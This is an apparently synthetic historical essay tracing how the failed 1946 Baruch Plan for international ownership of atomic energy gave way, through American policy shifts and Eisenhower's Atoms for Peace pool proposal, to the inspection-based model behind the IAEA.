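# From International Ownership to Safeguards: How the Baruch Plan's Failure Shaped the IAEA

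## The 1946 plan for an international owner of atomic energy

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The authority would have controlled the world's uranium, run the plants that make bomb material and kept research on atomic explosives to itself. It was never created. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, instead promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects material that states and companies own. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a short history from the Los Alamos laboratory, suggests that artificial intelligence may need international safeguards like those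 proposed in 1946.

### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Atomic bombs and nuclear power stations both rely on nuclear fission. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom and splits it, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can go on to split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Materials that can sustain this reaction, namely uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium, are called fissile. Of these, only uranium-235 occurs in nature in any quantity, and it makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

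Two industrial routes lead to bomb material. The first is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Most power stations use fuel at 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers prefer about 90. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) classes uranium at 20 per cent or more as highly enriched and as usable in a bomb without further enrichment. The same kind of plant can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, and most of the separation happens early. A tonne of natural uranium holds about 7 kg of uranium-235. If none of it were wasted, the operator would remove about 825 kg of uranium-238 to reach 4 per cent, and only about 167 kg more to reach 90.

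The second route uses a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, so a reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium whether or not its owner wants it. Reprocessing is the chemical extraction of that plutonium from the used fuel. A state that builds enrichment or reprocessing plants for its electricity supply therefore acquires much of the equipment and skill that a bomb programme needs, and can do so openly.

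Inspectors judge how much nuclear material matters by the IAEA's significant quantity, the approximate amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the content of ten tonnes of natural uranium. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium.

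### The case against inspection alone

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and its government did not expect the monopoly to last. In January the UN General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants. They were David Lilienthal, the chairman, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; and three industrial executives. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, including visits to the bomb plants, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

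The consultants had started, as most people did, with the idea that nations would promise not to make bombs, keep their own mines and reactors, and let international inspectors check compliance. They concluded unanimously that this offered no prospect of security.

The consultants' main reason was political. Peaceful and military work share most of the same steps, so an inspector who finds a plutonium reactor in good order has learned almost nothing about what its owner means to do with the plutonium. Neighbouring states would have to rely on the owner's good faith, which would be hard when a state could prepare a bomb in secret and use it without warning. Their suspicion would tempt them to start secret programmes of their own. Nations would also keep competing for uranium and building industrial capacity with war in mind. The consultants saw this rivalry as the main problem and thought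 no technical measures could make up for it.

International control also faced technical problems. Every stage from mine to weapon needed some control, and no single checkpoint was reliable enough alone. Nor could material be accounted for exactly. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001), a history drawn largely from the archives, cites one plant where the monthly material unaccounted for, the difference between the amount recorded and the amount measured, was between 1.1 and 2 per cent of the flow. At the upper rate, a plant that handled 400 kg of plutonium a month would show a gap of 8 kg, one significant quantity, even if nothing had been stolen. A theft of that size could therefore go unnoticed.

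Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone, and doubted that able scientists would sign up for what they called an "immense and dreary task". An agency that only policed would also fall behind the science, and its staff could hardly search for a factory whose working principle they did not know.

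All of this was a forecast. No international body had yet inspected a nuclear plant, and the figure of 300 was not based on any experience of doing so. The consultants called inspection a vital component of any system, but they wanted to make the task small enough to manage.

### What the Atomic Development Authority would do

Barnard and colleagues proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal, whatever the miner intends. They called the opening of such a mine a "red light". The same would apply to a reactor that makes plutonium, whatever the builder's explanation. They reasoned that it is much easier to spot an operation that should not exist than to judge whether a lawful one has an unlawful purpose.

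The plan had to separate dangerous activities from safe ones. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve with small changes, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning these materials into a weapon. The dangerous work would go to a new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, and the rest would stay with nations and companies, much of it under licence.

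| Activity | Who would do it | The Authority's part |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mining and refining | The Authority | Surveys deposits worldwide, owns or leases them, holds the stocks |
| Enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors, reprocessing | The Authority | Builds, owns and runs the plants; keeps title to the product |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Sole right |
| Power reactors on denatured fuel | Nations and companies | Reviews designs, leases the fuel, visits often |
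| Research reactors | Nations and companies | Approves designs, leases the fuel, inspects lightly |
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Nations and companies | Supplies some material; sets no limits on use |

Denatured fuel is fissile material mixed with other isotopes that make it unsuitable for weapons but leave it usable in a reactor. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a state could undo the mixing, though only with complex plant and considerable skill. They guessed that a state which seized the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. The licensed reactors would also depend on the Authority's plants for fuel. Those plants would generate about one kilowatt for each kilowatt the licensed reactors generated, so roughly half of the world's atomic power would come from an international monopoly.

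Confidence in denaturing soon weakened. Baruch told the UN that the public had overestimated it, and Ozga quotes a British official memorandum which held that, if denaturing proved useless, the activities classed as safe would be more or less limited to research. The plan also relied on the belief that rich uranium ore is rare, which Ozga counts among its mistaken assumptions.

Inspection would mostly happen in the course of other work. A geologist surveying for ore would notice an illicit mine, and an engineer visiting to advise on a leased reactor would see how its operators ran it. The consultants expected systematic inspection only for raw materials. If the Authority suspected illicit activity at a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state to open the site. The consultants offered this as a possibility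 to explore and left the details to negotiation.

The consultants accepted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the country where they stood. The charter would instead spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs and everyone would be warned.

In the UN talks, as Ozga recounts them, the defenders of international ownership thought strict supervision of nationally owned plants would not work as well. A government that owned a plant could dispute the Authority's decisions about the plant's output. As owner, the Authority could also choose the design that was easiest to guard over the cheapest one, which an inspector would have no power to do.

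### Baruch's additions and the Soviet reply

President Truman named Baruch as the American negotiator in March 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch kept most of the consultants' plan but made one major change, on enforcement. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

In his speech, printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked for penalties fixed in advance for five offences:

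- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto punishment in the Security Council. Baruch wanted to remove that power only for atomic violations: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that the response had to be fast because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

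Baruch was slightly less strict about ownership than the consultants, proposing "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. He insisted that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the nations had agreed on a system of control, with punishments for violations, and put it into effective operation. Until then, it would hand over information and facilities in stages.

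Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with the opposite sequence. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes his two resolutions. The first would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, require existing ones to be destroyed within three months, and have each state punish violators under its own law. The second would set up committees to discuss the exchange of scientific information and ways of ensuring compliance. Gromyko rejected any weakening of the veto. Western delegates objected that his ban included no way to check compliance, and in July he declared the American proposals unacceptable both as a whole and in their separate parts.

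Neither government moved much after that. The Department of Energy's historians write that a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. They also write that no one in Washington considered concessions on the Authority itself or on the stages. The Commission's scientific committee agreed that nothing in the known facts made effective control technically impossible, but its Soviet member called the finding hypothetical because most of the information came from the United States and was incomplete.

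On 31 December 1946 ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a first report built largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Baruch resigned soon afterwards. The Soviet Union opposed a second report outright in September 1947. By then it had offered periodic inspection of nationally owned plants, and the majority had rejected the offer as too weak. A former adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), compared the Soviet scheme with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1948 the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's work.

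In November 1948 the General Assembly, where no state had a veto, endorsed the majority's scheme as the necessary basis for effective control, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. This UN Plan was more detailed than Baruch's outline and in places more demanding. The Authority would set production quotas, and its inspectors could search factories, military installations and ships. The resolution was not binding, and Wu judges that its value lay mainly in propaganda.

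The Assembly also told the Commission to keep talking. The talks achieved little, and the Assembly suspended the Commission's work in November 1949, two months after news of the first Soviet atomic test. Summerscales dates the Commission's end to that year, but a core group of its members kept talking into 1950. Late in 1950, according to Physics Today's *Atomic Energy and Foreign Policy*, Truman proposed a single new commission for atomic and conventional weapons. The Assembly took up the idea and dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 January 1952. The Assembly's endorsement of the UN Plan still stood, and the United States had not withdrawn the proposal.

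## Why the United States stopped seeking international ownership, 1949–1953

The United States continued to formally support the UN Plan after 1949, but officials in Washington were giving it up piece by piece. Two histories follow this change closely. Ozga's draws on the files of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme and was separate from the UN commission of the same name. The other is *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* by David Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and then worked at the agency until 1981.

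### Secrecy and a corner in uranium

The United States had a fallback policy before the UN talks failed. At the end of July 1946, six weeks after Baruch's speech, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The Act barred Americans from exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective international safeguards existed. Fischer repeats an earlier historian's judgement that the Act made any early surrender of American bombs to international control virtually impossible without a new law.

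According to the *Official History of the USAEC*, the Act also required the AEC to own every nuclear facility and all the fissile material in the country, so private companies worked mainly as its contractors. The US government thus held the kind of monopoly at home that it was proposing for an international authority.

The other half of the fallback was control of uranium ore. Known deposits were few, and a country without uranium could not build a bomb. In October 1946 a member of the American delegation to the UN talks proposed to the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, that the United States and its allies hold so much of the world's uranium that any outsider "must pay the price of admission", meaning renounce nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and Canada did buy uranium jointly, through a body that Ozga calls the Combined Development Trust and Fischer the Joint Development Agency.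 Fischer writes that it arranged to buy all the uranium the Belgian Congo was producing and all that South Africa and Australia would later produce. For several years it took almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. In effect, the three governments were trying to buy part of the control over uranium that a treaty would have given the Atomic Development Authority.

The purchases could not include uranium inside the Soviet bloc. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Many American officials, including General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, had expected this to take as long as twenty years. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952. By then Norway and the Netherlands, which had played no part in the wartime project, were running a joint reactor, which showed that they could make plutonium.

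The United States kept the old controls but could now expect them only to slow other countries down. From June 1950 it coordinated its secrecy rules with Britain and Canada. It also tightened export controls, but these had gaps. Ozga notes that the British government used the American list of restricted goods but applied it loosely because it wanted to promote its own exports. The uranium arrangement lasted longer, until South Africa broke it in 1963 by selling France a large quantity without safeguards.

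### The problem of past production

The Soviet test also weakened the case for abolishing nuclear weapons. Two countries had now been making bomb material out of each other's sight, and any abolition plan would have to start by establishing how much each had made. American officials believed that the Soviet Union could not have hidden a stock of weapons or material in 1946, but by the early 1950s they thought it could do so fairly easily.

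A reactor makes plutonium roughly in proportion to the heat it has produced, so an inspector with reliable operating records could estimate the total. But the state under inspection keeps those records. In November 1953 S. G. English, head of the chemistry branch of the AEC's research division, reviewed the possible methods of checking. Ozga reports that English estimated an "accuracy" of 5 to 20 per cent for the past output of reactors, which must mean the margin of error. Reprocessing plants would be harder to check, and enrichment plants nearly impossible. The AEC knew from accounting for its own past output that some uncertainty would remain even with wide cooperation.

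Suppose a state declares that it has made 1,000 kg of plutonium. If inspectors can check that figure only to within 5 per cent, they cannot rule out another 50 kg, or another 200 kg if the error is 20 per cent. The IAEA much later set a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, and by that measure the possible excess is about 6 to 25 significant quantities. The uncertainty grows with the declared total, so for 10,000 kg the same errors would cover 500 to 2,000 kg, or about 63 to 250 significant quantities.

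Abolition is nearly impossible if inspectors cannot account for all the bomb material already produced. If every other government gave up its bombs, one that had kept back even six would have a monopoly. The problem would not fade with time, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Every year that negotiations failed added to the amount of material that inspectors would one day have to take on trust.

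Most of these problems would not apply to controlling future production. Inspectors would be in the plant while it ran, could measure each batch as it came out, and could investigate a discrepancy while the evidence was fresh. Under the UN Plan, the Authority would also own the material. AEC analysts therefore still thought that control "on a current and continuing basis" would be technologically feasible once the plan was fully working.

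In a letter to the State Department, published as *The United States Atomic Energy Commission to the Assistant Secretary of State* (1952), AEC chairman Gordon Dean wrote that growing stocks in both countries made it increasingly difficult to confirm by purely technical means what the Soviet Union had produced, and that "complete assurance cannot be gained" that way. In the same paragraph he said that this did not affect the adequacy of the UN Plan. The two statements are consistent only if the plan was meant to control future production. Baruch had presented it as a route to abolition, which inspectors could no longer fully verify. In November 1954 John Hall, the AEC's director of international affairs, drew the conclusion that Dean had avoided, and called continued support for a control system aimed at total abolition unrealistic.

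The Soviet bomb also undercut the punishments Baruch had insisted on. Lewis Strauss, who became AEC chairman in 1953, observed that year that nobody could enforce an agreement against the Soviet Union without risking nuclear war.

The argument from past production applied only to the United States, the Soviet Union and, before long, Britain, a limit that officials seem to have overlooked. A country that had never run a plutonium reactor had no past production to verify, so the 1946 case for international ownership still largely held there. The AEC nevertheless concluded generally that if large hidden stocks might already exist, there was no longer much point in the UN Plan's restrictions on dangerous plants that produced power. This reasoning makes sense for the Soviet Union, where plutonium from a power reactor would add little to what the government might already have hidden, but it is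 much weaker for a country starting from nothing, where the same plutonium could supply a first bomb.

### Three changed beliefs

Ozga argues that political events changed American thinking about control more than technical ones did, and identifies three beliefs that took hold in these years. One was that some control is better than none. In 1946 the consultants had concluded that inspecting nationally owned plants offered no prospect of security. In January 1950 Dean Rusk, then deputy under secretary of state, saw the remaining options as no control or "something different", and few officials liked the idea of no control.

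Worry about other countries also moved the United States away from international ownership. By the time of Eisenhower's speech in December 1953, about twenty countries had vigorous atomic programmes. Several in western Europe could have built a bomb on their own, and they seemed more interested in acquiring the technology than in controlling it. The AEC therefore moved from guarding secrets towards preventing the spread of the industrial capacity to make bomb material. An imperfect system might still help prevent that spread, even if it could never disarm the Soviet Union.

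Better measurement made this easier to accept. Since 1946, the unexplained gaps in plant accounts had shrunk and become more predictable, checks needed fewer inspectors, and the cost of accounting for material had fallen to less than a tenth of the original figure. But enrichment by gaseous diffusion remained hard to check, and one AEC study concluded that a fifth of the operating staff at a reprocessing plant would have to be inspectors.

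Other technical changes made the UN Plan harder to carry out. Scientists gave up on permanently denaturing fuel, so an authority would have had to control more of the industry than the consultants had proposed. Mining had spread to more places, so illicit mines were harder to spot. Hydrogen bombs added lithium and deuterium to the materials to track, and both come from ordinary industry and are not radioactive. AEC analysts did not think any of these changes made the plan unworkable.

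Officials also came to see nuclear energy as a commodity, although one with a military use. The AEC's accounting rules for fissile material reflected this change. In March 1950 it relaxed the rules for small quantities, since the Soviet Union now made its own material and had little reason to steal a few grams. In June 1953 it began basing the rules on the material's dollar cost instead of its strategic value, arguing that business prudence would prevent losses.

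Commercial pressure was behind this. The Soviet Union was starting work on its first nuclear power plant, of 5 megawatts, and Britain on its first, of 50 megawatts. Fischer writes that American corporations were beginning to fear losing markets to the British and the Canadians, and that the United States was also having a wider argument about private and public ownership. The AEC wanted American industry to compete abroad under safeguards. Both the AEC and the State Department feared that a Soviet lead in nuclear power would damage American standing. In 1954 Congress replaced the McMahon Act with a law that let private companies own nuclear plants.

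In 1946 no commercial reactor existed, so governments that offered to hand over their rights under international ownership had little sense of what they were giving up. Ozga thinks this made them readier to accept control. By 1953 it was clear what they would lose, and there were companies to complain about it. The US government was also preparing to end its own monopoly at home, which left it poorly placed to press for a worldwide one.

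The belief that governments could control civil and military uses separately was the largest break with 1946, when the consultants had started from the fact that the two share most of the same steps. The change came from a new American estimate of the risk, not from the physics. Because the United States was going to keep its arsenal, a small diversion of nuclear material elsewhere would not upset the balance of power as it would in a disarmed world. AEC staff could therefore say that safeguards on civil plants might be "somewhat less" strict than those for disarmament. The nuclear powers would negotiate any limits on their own weapons separately. Ozga objects that this reasoning considered only the Soviet Union and overlooked regional threats. A single bomb that mattered little to the United States could seriously threaten the neighbours of the state that built it.

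### Concessions, and a French alternative

At the UN, American delegates began to soften the plan between 1951 and 1953. Ozga lists four changes:

- The United States would support the UN Plan only until someone devised a better or equally effective one.
- Inspection could come into force in stages as disarmament proceeded.
- "Ownership" by the Authority need not mean an international commercial monopoly.
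- The provisions on the veto, over which Baruch had fought hardest, could be waived.

The last two gave up much of what Moscow had attacked in 1946, but they changed little, partly because they did not settle whose concessions would come first. Since 1946, American and Soviet officials had each insisted that the other side make its main concession first. Dean's letter shows how cautious the new offer on stages was. He wanted the location, number and types of bombs disclosed in a fifth and final stage, and he wanted complete agreement on a plan of international control before anyone entered the third.

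In 1952 France went further and proposed replacing international control with "continuous inspection", under which states would manage their own nuclear power while inspectors monitored them. French officials said they still preferred the UN Plan, but that governments were more likely to accept this one. The proposal was close to the system the IAEA later ran, except that IAEA inspectors visit most plants only periodically.

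Washington refused, for reasons taken almost directly from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. National management would make it harder to prevent diversion and to find secret plants, and it would leave states free to build up stockpiles of fissile material, which a government could seize all at once. These were serious objections, and the last applied no matter how good the inspectors were. Ozga records that the Soviet Union refused to discuss continuous inspection with the United States, so we cannot know whether the French were right about what others would accept.

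Tactical concerns also shaped the American attitude. In the spring of 1952 Jules Moch, the French representative on the UN Disarmament Commission, circulated a draft treaty that tried to tie atomic control to cuts in conventional forces. Acheson (1952), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France*, replied that such a treaty should be the last step, after the parts had been agreed, and that Moch wanted to make it the first. The Americans had liked Moch's earlier version even less, because it would have banned atomic weapons and stopped their manufacture before effective controls existed, the order Gromyko had proposed. A companion telegram expressed suspicion that Moch wanted an appearance of progress, which would give French Socialists and others grounds to delay ratifying the treaty for a joint west European army.

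In April 1953, three months after Eisenhower took office, his administration reaffirmed the U.S. objections to Moch's draft and described them as fully applicable, in a note published as the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Ambassador (Bonnet)* (1953). American diplomats were still rejecting a weaker system while AEC officials were working out why the United States might have to accept one.

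### The Oppenheimer panel and Operation Candor

Meanwhile, officials working on military strategy were redefining the danger. In April 1950, NSC 68, a National Security Council paper, assumed that the Soviet Union would attack once it could destroy a hundred American cities, and with them the industry that had won the Second World War. According to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes, *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), American intelligence expected about half of the Soviet bombs to reach their targets, so the Soviet Union would need 200, which it might have by the middle of 1954.

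NSC 68 also considered how control might delay that date. One option was to eliminate existing stocks and limit new production, which would in practice have meant destroying every plant that could make fissile material in quantity. This was simpler than international ownership because nothing dangerous would be left to own, but the world would have had to suspend any peaceful use that needed large amounts of the material. NSC 68 doubted that Moscow would agree without being convinced that nuclear power was impractical.

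In April 1952 Acheson, by now Secretary of State, appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament under Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped to write the 1946 report. The other members were Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime science; Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency; John Dickey of Dartmouth College; and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) show that its officials expected little. Paul Nitze, a senior official there, told the panel that nothing could begin without an armistice in Korea, and that the Russians probably valued the talks as a propaganda forum and did not want progress.

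Two of the consultants looked for undemanding tests of Soviet good faith. Dulles suggested that each side open a single factory or arms installation to a neutral UN commission. Bush proposed that the two governments promise not to test a hydrogen bomb, a pledge that the United States could check without sending anyone into Soviet territory. The governments made no such pledge, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952.

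The panel reported in January 1953 that atomic bombs could now be decisive only "in considerable numbers", which had not been clear in 1945 and 1946. It therefore argued that the aim should be to cut stockpiles and bomber fleets until neither side had to fear a sudden knockout blow. The panel could not say exactly where that threshold lay. It estimated that the Soviet Union might need as few as 600 bombs to ruin the American economy beyond recovery, or 15,000 if American air defences performed very well.

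Inspectors can tolerate more error when the goal is a ceiling rather than abolition. In the illustrative case above, a check on 1,000 kg of plutonium left room for roughly 6 to 25 hidden bombs, which is tolerable against a threshold of 600. With a stock ten times larger, the uncertainty would rise to as many as 250 bombs, so the argument holds only while declared stocks stay fairly small. The panel also thought that checks had to be unintrusive, or the Soviet Union would reject them as it had rejected the Baruch Plan. A large international body with its own plants and geologists inside every country did not meet that condition.

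The panel's other main recommendation was that the president tell the public and Moscow more about American weapons. The panel feared that a government that misjudged the other side's strength might launch a preventive war. Eisenhower took up the idea, and his adviser C. D. Jackson led the drafting of a series of speeches under the name Operation Candor. In an April 1953 address, Eisenhower still called for international control of atomic energy but did not say how it would work. Later drafts of the Candor speeches dwelt on Soviet bombs and ruined cities, and his staff found them too grim to use. After the Soviet Union tested a weapon of about 0.4 megatons in August, some twenty times as powerful as its first, Jackson and Strauss were looking for something more hopeful for the president to offer.

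### The ownership plan of late 1953

Even then, the AEC had to consider international ownership again. In the autumn of 1953 Edward Teller, the physicist who had led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb, went to Sterling Cole, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy. Teller was troubled that nothing had come of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Because he believed only the Soviet Union opposed the report's model, he wanted the government to pursue it anyway. Cole took the matter to Strauss.

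The AEC was already considering a modified version of the UN Plan as a long-term goal. An international agency would own the world's fissile material and every reprocessing and fuel fabrication plant. Mining and enrichment would stop except where a specific peaceful purpose required them. Nations could run other facilities within limits and under continuous inspection. Inspectors would also look for secret plants and track lithium, deuterium and tritium. The agency would do less of the work itself than under the 1946 plan and rely more on inspection, but it would still own the fissile material.

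Its designers claimed less for it than the consultants had for the original. They thought a government making an organised effort could evade the system and obtain bombs. Inspection would probably give warning of any serious diversion from peaceful plants but could not be relied on to prevent one.

Ozga and Fischer interpret this episode somewhat differently. Fischer describes policymakers who had concluded that further talk of nuclear disarmament was pointless, and that neither international ownership nor the McMahon Act's secrecy would work. Ozga holds that American officials set the UN Plan aside as unattainable in the near future without rejecting its principles. The AEC papers support Ozga's account of the AEC's own analysts, who kept writing that the plan was technically sound. Fischer's account fits the White House better, because Eisenhower wanted a proposal that did not depend on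 first settling the whole question of control. His speech of 8 December 1953, which offered the UN a shared pool of nuclear material, superseded both Teller's appeal and the AEC's revised plan.

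## Eisenhower's proposal for a shared pool of nuclear material

Eisenhower came to the UN from a conference in Bermuda on 8 December 1953, having shown Winston Churchill a draft of his speech there. Much of the text, printed in the Eisenhower Library's *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953), kept the frankness of Operation Candor. He said that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions, that its bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and that its stockpile was many times greater than all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He added that even a vast lead in weapons would not protect a country against surprise attack.

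Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, start handing over uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an International Atomic Energy Agency under the UN. They would settle the ratio of contributions in private talks. He expected the first contributions to be small.

### How the pool would work

The agency would store and guard the material governments handed over, then release it for use in medicine, agriculture and research, and especially to generate electricity in what Eisenhower called "the power-starved areas of the world". Material in the agency's store could not go into a bomb. But Eisenhower did not ask governments to stop producing more, so the stocks available for weapons would fall only if governments gave material up faster than they produced it.

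The scheme avoided the problem of past production, which had undermined the UN Plan as a route to abolition. The agency had to measure only the material delivered to its own store, so nobody needed to find out how much plutonium the Soviet Union had already made. Eisenhower said the proposal's great virtue was that governments could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at complete worldwide inspection. However, other countries would not know how much material a government still had.

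Eisenhower also promised that scientists could make the store almost immune to surprise seizure. NuclearPolicy101 reports that Strauss suggested diluting the material in so much liquid that anyone who wanted enough for one bomb would have to take a supertanker full of it. That would protect the store, but not the fuel after it had left for a reactor. Eisenhower did not mention safeguards on the countries that received the fuel. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, written in 1956, described the need for them as "at least implicit" in the speech.

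Eisenhower and his staff called the idea "Baruch by the backdoor", which was only partly accurate. Like the Atomic Development Authority, the agency would have had sole control of fissile material, but only some of it rather than nearly all. Governments would have kept their mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and would have decided for themselves how much material to give.

### Equal contributions from unequal stocks

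If the larger power has 100 units of fissile material, the smaller has 30, and each gives 10, they are left with 90 and 20. The gap is still 70 units, but the larger power now has 4.5 times as much as the smaller, up from 3.3 times, because it gave up a tenth of its stock and the smaller power gave up a third. After three such rounds, the larger power has 70 units left and the smaller has none.

The larger power can give more than the smaller one and still increase its relative lead, as long as it gives less than 3.3 units, the starting ratio, for each unit the smaller power gives.

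| Larger power gives | Smaller power gives | Stocks left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 and 30 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 and 20 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 80 and 20 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 70 and 20 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 60 and 20 | 3.0 |

In *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower* (1953), written two days after the speech, Eisenhower gave his reasons for making it. One was that the United States could give up two or three times as much nuclear material as the Russians and still improve its relative position.

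The absolute size of the stocks mattered too, since the Oppenheimer panel had wanted both sides below the level needed for a knockout blow. If that level were 25 units, one round of equal contributions would put the smaller power below it and leave the larger one far above. According to NuclearPolicy101, the pool appealed to Eisenhower because the United States had far more material and more plants, so it could contribute without losing its lead, while large Soviet contributions would keep Moscow short of a knockout stockpile. If Moscow refused, it would lose favour with poorer countries that hoped for nuclear power. Strauss warned Eisenhower that the pool would not delay the danger for long once the Soviet Union had true hydrogen bombs, which need only a fraction of the fissile material for the same explosive power.

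Eisenhower may still have been sincere about disarmament. Fischer writes that Eisenhower expected it to be very gradual and, in his bleaker moments, thought the United States might have to keep its military strength for forty years. But the Soviet government had little reason to choose a route to disarmament that would leave it relatively weaker at each step.

### Molotov's objection

The United States and the Soviet Union began private talks in January 1954 and first disagreed about what to discuss. Dulles wanted to start with the agency. The Soviet government insisted that every second meeting deal with a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. On 30 January, at a conference in Berlin, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, handed Dulles a draft declaration in which the United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Communist China would unconditionally renounce the use of nuclear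 weapons. The United States would not accept the ban, or Communist China as a participant.

The United States supplied an outline of the agency on 19 March. Molotov gave Dulles his reply in Geneva on 27 April. He argued that small contributions to the pool would not reduce the material going into weapons and might give the world the false impression that governments were dealing with the problem. He also argued that an agency promoting nuclear power stations would increase the world's supply of weapon material, because the stations make it as a by-product.

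He was right on both counts. The first follows from the lack of any limit on production. As for the second, a reactor burning natural uranium makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. At 100 megawatts of heat for 300 days a year, it would make about 27 kg of plutonium a year, more than three significant quantities. Fischer quotes the American negotiator Gerard Smith, who recalled having to explain to a doubtful Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When Soviet officials asked how the United States would stop the spread of this material, the Americans' best reply was that "ways could be found".

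The State Department's planning staff under Robert Bowie proposed that the agency create and run multilateral fuel centres, so that developing countries would not enrich uranium or separate plutonium themselves. This would have restored an important part of the 1946 plan. NuclearPolicy101 considers the idea sound in theory but very ambitious, since the agency did not yet exist and only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France knew how to do the work.

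In their official response, the Americans claimed less for the pool. On 1 May and 9 July they told Moscow that the proposal was not a measure for controlling atomic weapons, but a limited start on peaceful cooperation that might make disarmament easier to discuss later. In the speech, however, Eisenhower had said that any plan he sent to Congress would have to "begin to diminish" the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles. Moscow had treated the pool as a proposal about weapons, and what Dulles told Congress in 1956 supported that reading. He said that the main attraction of Atoms for Peace, and of a proposed halt to the production of bomb material, was that they would help keep the Soviet Union from acquiring enough for a completely devastating attack.

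### From bank to clearing house

In September 1954 the Soviet government said it was willing to examine American ideas for preventing diversion. Dulles told the General Assembly the next day that the United States would go ahead with other countries whether or not the Soviet Union joined. Without Soviet participation, however, the pool could not work as disarmament, because the United States and perhaps Britain would be moving material into an international store while the Soviet stock kept growing.

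On 5 November the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, told the Assembly that the agency might do better to act as a "clearing-house for requests" than to take custody of fissile material. A clearing house would take a request, for example from a country that needed fuel for a research reactor, and find a government willing to supply it, whereas a bank would hold the material itself and decide who received it. The supplying government would keep the material until it shipped the fuel, so the agency would have no stock to offer a country that every supplier had turned down. The arrangement also would not require any government to reduce its weapons material.

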